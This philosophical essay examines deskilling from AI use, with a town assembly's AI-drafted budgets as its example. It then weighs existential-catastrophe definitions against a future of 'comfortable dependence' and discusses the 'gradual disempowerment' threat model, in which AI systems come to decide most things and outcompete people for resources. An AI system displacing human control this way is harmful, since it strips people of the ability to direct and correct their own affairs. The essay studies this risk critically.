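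A liberal can easily accept a library, because nobody has to use it. Regulating AI assistants is harder to defend, because it could prevent adults from buying the one they want. Ferdman suggests that assistants could limit the length of sessions and guide people towards managing without them. If these were default settings that adults could switch off, they would keep their choice, and those who had never thought about it would get more practice at doing things without an assistant. A liberal would have to accept that some people would switch the settings off within a day.

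People who are too young to choose, or not yet born, have a stronger claim than adults to having abilities kept in use. Natali and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, warn that if AI systems always supply the answer, trainee doctors may miss the difficult decisions they would have learned from, which could leave a generation of doctors less prepared to work without AI. Unlike an experienced doctor who decides she no longer needs a skill, these trainees would never have had the choice. The philosopher Charles Ess describes an extreme case, in which people don't mind being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what it was to pursue autonomy.

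The right to an open future, which Kärki and Laakasuo also invoke, comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1980). He argued that children have some rights they can't yet exercise, and that adults violate these rights now if they close off the choices in advance. Nobody can keep every option open for a child, because an hour spent on the violin can't also be spent on Greek. The right therefore supports teaching all children general abilities, such as reading and judging reasons, that they can use to acquire others later. For more specialised skills, it supports keeping enough teachers and good records.

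None of this requires every adult to practise. Society can meet its duty to future accountants by paying a few willing people to stay good at accounting. Its duty to future citizens requires more people to take part, because children are unlikely to learn how people govern themselves if they grow up among adults who don't. But that is mainly a reason to hold real debates and give people a chance to influence the outcome. Forcing reluctant adults to attend might teach children that self-government is a chore.

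### Keeping the assembly in practice

A required exercise is easiest to justify for assembly members. They chose to stand for office, and the residents, including children who can't vote, will suffer if nobody can replace a bad draft. The town can't solve the problem by holding members responsible for their lost skills, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

How often members do the exercise makes some difference. If they write a whole budget once every four years, their ability in the simple model eventually cycles between 0.34 just after an exercise and 0.17 just before the next. If they write a quarter of a budget each year, it stays at 0.25. The average is the same, but the yearly version avoids the worst years and reaches new members sooner. These figures would be higher for people who had once learned budgeting well. The town would also have to supervise the exercise, because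 many of Shen and Tamkin's paid participants used AI after agreeing not to.

"Unaided" should mean without the system that might fail. A blind member should have her screen reader, and nobody needs to give up spreadsheets. Yao warns that requiring people to do every step alone can penalize them for disability, poverty or a lack of preparation. If the exercise took up ten weeks of evenings, people with young children might stop standing for election, and the town would lose many capable members in order to protect one ability.

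A paid reserve of specialists would need no compulsion. Suppose thirty towns share five budget-writers who each earn $80,000 a year, for a total of $400,000, or about $13,300 per town. Each specialist would write one town's real budget every year without AI, since people who only check drafts may lose the ability to write them. The reserve would cope well if one town's system failed. But if all thirty systems failed at once because they came from the same supplier, and each budget took a specialist ten weeks, the reserve would finish only five budgets in that time. The specialists would do better to guide each town's own staff, which works only if the staff know enough to follow them.

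A reserve also can't supply political judgement. The specialists can tell members what closing the swimming pool would save, but the residents elected the members to decide whether to close it. Yao points out that a community may preserve a few experts and still leave most of the people affected with no usable way to get reasons or remedies.

The town could preserve judgement by changing the AI system to leave this part of the work to members. Before drafting anything, the system could ask them to rank their priorities. It could then produce two drafts, one sparing the schools and one sparing the roads, and ask members to explain their choice. Yao calls such demands "formative friction" and distinguishes them from pointless paperwork that only keeps people out. The demands should be proportionate to the stakes, and users should be able to challenge them.

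Some evidence supports this approach. Students who got hints from AI learned more than those who got answers, and pilots whose attention stayed on the flight did better at the thinking that flying requires. But neither group was running a town for twenty years, and the *Workshop on Human Agency and Skill in AI‑Supported Work* still lists how design affects expertise as a question for researchers. A busy member could easily type "looks fine" in every box. A supplier that wanted satisfied customers would also have a reason to remove the boxes, so the town might need to require them in its contract.

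Yao advises teachers to ask students to respond to an objection they haven't seen before, because a teacher learns little from long records of how students used AI. The town could do something similar at its public budget hearing. A resident might ask what the members would cut if the regional grant fell by a tenth, and the members would have to answer without consulting the system. This would take an evening and test the ability that residents most need them to have.

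The best arrangement is probably for the reserve to keep the technical skill and for members to practise judgement in their ordinary work on the budget. A short yearly exercise could then show whether this is enough. Yao proposes that institutions write down in advance which capacity a new system puts at risk, who needs it, how they will keep using it, and what sign of trouble should lead to a review. For the town, the sign might be that fewer than half of the members can explain the largest change in this year's draft. The town could then bring back a fuller exercise before the accountant who would have to run it retires.

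The town would still have to decide what to do about a member who refused to take part. Barring her from the budget vote would leave the people who elected her unrepresented in it, and a fine would bother a poor member more than a rich one. The town could instead publish who took part and let voters decide how much they care.

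## Does humanity keep its potential if it never uses it?

If people everywhere let AI systems decide how the future should go, and forgot how to decide it themselves, they would have nobody to ask for help, unlike a town that can no longer write its own budget and can ask a neighbouring town. Philosophers call the worst losses of this size existential catastrophes, and many define the term using humanity's "potential". A species' potential resembles a person's capability, because it consists of what could still happen, whether or not it ever does. Other philosophers look at what is likely to happen, which is closer to functioning. The two approaches can lead to different judgments about a humanity that keeps its best options but never takes them.

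### Losing potential and failing to realise it

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or suffer the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. Later in the paper, he restated the second part as the permanent and drastic "failure of that life to realize its potential". The two wordings differ for people who could do much better but never do, because they fail to realise their potential without destroying it.

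One of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk comes close to this case. In what he calls "unconsummated realization", humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use, so it achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have. He also requires that nobody can feasibly fix the failure later. A humanity that could always change course would therefore not qualify in any particular year, although it might achieve as little over its whole history as one that was stuck.

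In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a failed world with no way back would each destroy it. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's remark that he deliberately left open exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. He also left the thresholds vague, though he says that a catastrophe is existential only if very little potential remains, and he includes cases with a remote chance of recovery.

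Ord thinks an existential catastrophe can happen without suffering. If our potential greatly exceeds what we have now, anything that locked in the current state of civilisation would count. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child may be happy today, but she may already have lost most of the lives she could have led, and that is a loss of capability. Convergence Analysis treats a humanity that keeps its potential but never uses it well as a separate scenario, and does not count it as an existential catastrophe.

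### An option that stays open but becomes unlikely

A humanity that has only a small chance of doing better is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. We would have to retract the label "permanent loss of potential" if people did escape, but withholding it leaves out exactly the kind of event we have most reason to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. A later escape would raise expected value again, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a very large gain of this kind an existential eucatastrophe.

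An invented example shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose that humanity has two possible long-term futures. In the better one, worth 100, people direct their own affairs and use technology superbly. In the other, which we can call comfortable dependence, AI systems look after people well and decide nearly everything for them. It is worth 10, and extinction would be worth 0. At first there is a 50% chance that humanity will take the better future, so expected value is

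0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55.

After a century of growing delegation, the chance is 1%, although the better future is still open. Expected value is now

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

| | At first | After a century | If the option then closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better future | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Value of the best reachable future | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Expected value | 55 | 10.9 | 10 |

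If potential means the value of the best future people can still reach, humanity loses none of it during the century and 90% on the day the option closes. If it means expected value, humanity loses 80% during the century and only 8% of the remainder on the last day. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that a humanity that fell under the regime and then lost its last hope of escape would suffer two existential catastrophes. In the comfortable version, the second is only a small loss in expected value, because people were already almost certain to end up with a future worth 10.

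In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues against measuring potential by the best possible future. She describes a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling. This would surely be a catastrophe, even though a wonderful future would still be possible. She also doubts that anything ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could bring humanity back. If we ignore such possibilities because they are so improbable, we are measuring potential partly by probability. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

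### Would people succeed if they tried?

The 1% figure doesn't show whether people would reach the better future if they tried, which matters a great deal for a capability. Suppose that at first there is a 50% chance that people will try, and that they would certainly succeed if they did. Their chance of getting there could fall to 1% because they become unwilling, with only a 1% chance that they will try but success still certain if they do. It could also fall to 1% because they become unable, with the same chance of trying as before but only a 2% chance of success if they do.

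If a failed attempt leaves people in comfortable dependence, expected value is 10.9 either way. But if they did try, the unwilling people would get 100, while the unable ones would get, on average,

0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 10 = 11.8.

In Robeyns's terms, the capability is 100% robust among the unwilling and 2% robust among the unable. The unwilling are like the assembly members in case 2, who can write a budget but never do, while the unable are close to case 4, where nobody could write one.

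Greaves considers a definition, also discussed by Ord, in which humanity's potential is its expected value if it follows the best possible course of action. This definition most resembles a capability. She rejects it, arguing that many worrying scenarios are catastrophes precisely because we don't expect humanity to act well. A world dictatorship might end tomorrow if everybody, including the dictators, did the best thing possible, so by this definition it might destroy very little potential.

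Her objection is a good reason not to use this as the only measure, since an option that people will almost certainly never take does little for future people. But it still helps to know why people have become less likely to take it. Teachers and good records might help those who have become unable to, but would do nothing for those who have become unwilling, who might need to hear a case for the better future, or might have heard it and disagreed.

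The fall could also just reflect better information. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. When people find out, their estimate of their prospects collapses, but she thinks the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. She therefore prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. Suppose historians study three centuries of comfortable dependence and conclude that humanity was never likely to choose anything else. They may lower their estimate from 50% to 1% even if humanity lost nothing in that time.

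### What is comfortable dependence worth?

Someone who accepts the definition by expected value still has to decide what counts as a large fraction. Greaves suggests it might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. The invented loss of 80% falls between the two. That figure depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to comfortable dependence, which people could easily dispute.

| Value of comfortable dependence | Expected value at first | Expected value after a century | Share lost |
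|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 5.0 | 90% |
| 10 | 55 | 10.9 | 80% |
| 50 | 75 | 50.5 | 33% |
| 80 | 90 | 80.2 | 11% |

The century of delegation is an existential catastrophe if dependence is worth less than about 32 with a threshold of 50%, or less than about 4 with a threshold of 90%.

A low figure may have nothing to do with dependence. Bostrom estimates that if Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. If humanity spread through the reachable universe, there could be at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. Someone who adds up the value of all these lives would therefore give a comfortable humanity that stayed on Earth a figure near zero. But AI systems might well take a dependent humanity to other stars, and someone who cares only about the number of happy people could then put dependence at 80 or more.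 The Effective Altruism Forum post *Sequence summary* objects to calling a long-lasting interstellar future of lower value an "existential" catastrophe, since nobody has stopped existing.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy, so he would give a low figure however comfortable people were. He imagines AI that is much more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. As its advice improves, people let it decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and institutions come to prefer its decisions to human ones. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who can't look after their own interests. He expects people to lose the ability to make decisions, think critically and even care for one another. Losing these skills would make it harder for them to take back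 control, and would also give them a good reason not to try.

Krook supports his claim about autonomy with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery said that enslaved people were content. Krook answers by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. From this and other evidence, Krook concludes that a captive can never be truly happy. But if the slave has no real happiness, the example doesn't show that happiness cannot make up for lost freedom. Slavery is also a poor comparison for people who hand over their decisions willingly and could take them back, though it fits better once they no longer can.

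Krook also assumes that deciding for ourselves will become illogical once AI would get us better results, and that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy. These assumptions are hard to combine, because if the second is true, it would never be illogical to keep deciding for ourselves. Krook could reply that people give up their autonomy one decision at a time, about a dinner or a job application, and that no single decision seems worth getting wrong just to make it oneself.

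### From one person to a species

Sen and Nussbaum developed the capability approach to assess individual lives. Nussbaum treats each person as an end, so a society can't make up for one person's missing capabilities by giving more to somebody else. Humanity doesn't choose in the way a person does. Someone who fasts makes the choice and goes without food himself, but when one generation stops using an ability, its members enjoy the free time and their great-grandchildren may have to do without the ability.

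Those great-grandchildren would have a complaint under Nussbaum's theory, which holds that each of them should have the central capabilities, including practical reason. They would only need to show that they are below the threshold, not that they would have been better off if their ancestors had behaved differently. This matters because, as Greaves points out, even small changes in what people do affect who is born later, so different choices by their ancestors would probably have led to other people existing in their place.

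But if all our descendants stay above the threshold, none of them has this complaint, even if humanity gives up a far better future. Anyone who thinks this would still be a terrible loss needs another reason. One is that better lives were possible, whoever would have lived them. Another comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes. Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and for a more just society. On this view, we owe the project some loyalty, and a generation that let it lapse would be disloyal even if nobody born later was badly off.

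Bostrom also argues that because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise it and steer towards it. This ability has option value, as a fallback skill does when an AI service might fail. But he doesn't think keeping the options is enough. He wants a future humanity with great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely", and good judgement may be hard to keep without practice.

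The four cases from the town show how later generations might inherit fewer options without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose people now have to make very large decisions, such as whether to settle other planets and how much authority to give AI systems. The first generation draws up its own plans and compares them with the AI's, as in case 1. Their children could still do this but don't, because they find the AI's plans good enough, as in case 2. The grandchildren learn from people who seldom planned anything themselves, so they can produce an alternative only with another AI system's help, as in case 3. The great-grandchildren may reject the AI's plan, but nobody alive could write another, as in case 4.

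Only the second generation resembles the man who fasts. The fourth resembles the woman who starves, though it may live very comfortably. Neither generation chose to lose the ability, which the second still had. If enough records and related skills survive, people might recover it, as they recovered spoken Hebrew. Someone who measures potential by the best possible future would then say that even the fourth generation has its full potential. That would not satisfy Nussbaum, because the people alive in the meantime have only a formal option to use the ability.

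A loss spread over generations is also easy to miss if we look for a single event. Suppose that the chance of taking the better future starts at 50% and halves in each generation, so that it is below 1% after six. In the first generation, expected value falls from 55 to 32.5, a loss of 41%, and each later generation loses a smaller share of what it inherits. With a threshold of 50%, no single generation causes an existential catastrophe, although together the six lose about 80% of the expected value.

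One definition Greaves considers compares expected value at any two dates, so it can treat all six generations as one catastrophe. For slow disasters such as climate change, Ord instead dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. That works well if an ability eventually becomes impossible to recover. But a humanity that could always turn back would never reach such a point, however long it went without doing so.

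### Keeping the skills and losing the power

People could also remain able to plan their own future but have no power to carry out their plans. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also just by being needed. For more than a century, for example, about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to paying for labour, and people spend much of this money on what they want. If AI systems took over most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

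Suppose all the workers in a country go on strike. If their labour produces 60% of output, most of the economy stops and the government has to negotiate. If it produces 2%, the government can wait. The strikers may be equally skilled and determined in both cases. In Nussbaum's terms, the workers in the second case still have their internal capabilities but have lost the combined capability, because outside conditions have changed. Practice without AI might keep the assembly members able to write a budget, but it would not restore these workers' bargaining power.

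Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that AI systems rebel or conspire against people. Firms that let AI make decisions could do better than those that wait for human approval. They could then use their wealth to buy political influence, which could lead to rules that favour still more AI. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens. Skills would probably suffer too, since people and firms have little incentive to invest in training for work they expect AI to take over. This could start before AI is able to do the work.

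Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people may live well on investments or a basic income while nearly all economic activity comes to serve the AI systems' own operations. They regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life doesn't fall below its current level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. If relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment, that risk lowers the value of comfortable dependence. In the invented example, a 40% chance that it ended in extinction would reduce its value from 10 to 6.

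A government can remain responsive without depending on its citizens' labour. Norway gets a lot of its government revenue from oil and is still a democracy. Pensioners do no paid work, and politicians court their votes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs people to teach, nurse and serve in the army. These examples show that political rights can protect people whose work a country doesn't need, but they are weaker evidence about a country that needs almost nobody's work.

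In a 2025 reply, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why people should not go on owning AI systems, with ownership widely spread and plenty of checks and balances. This would give them income and legal control without having to work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour, because there would be too much of it, moving too fast and too complex to follow. An owner might collect dividends from a company and have the right to overrule its AI managers without knowing when to use it. Many shareholders already know little about how their companies work, but they can still dismiss the directors. That power is useful because they can find other people, or other AI systems, to run the company differently.
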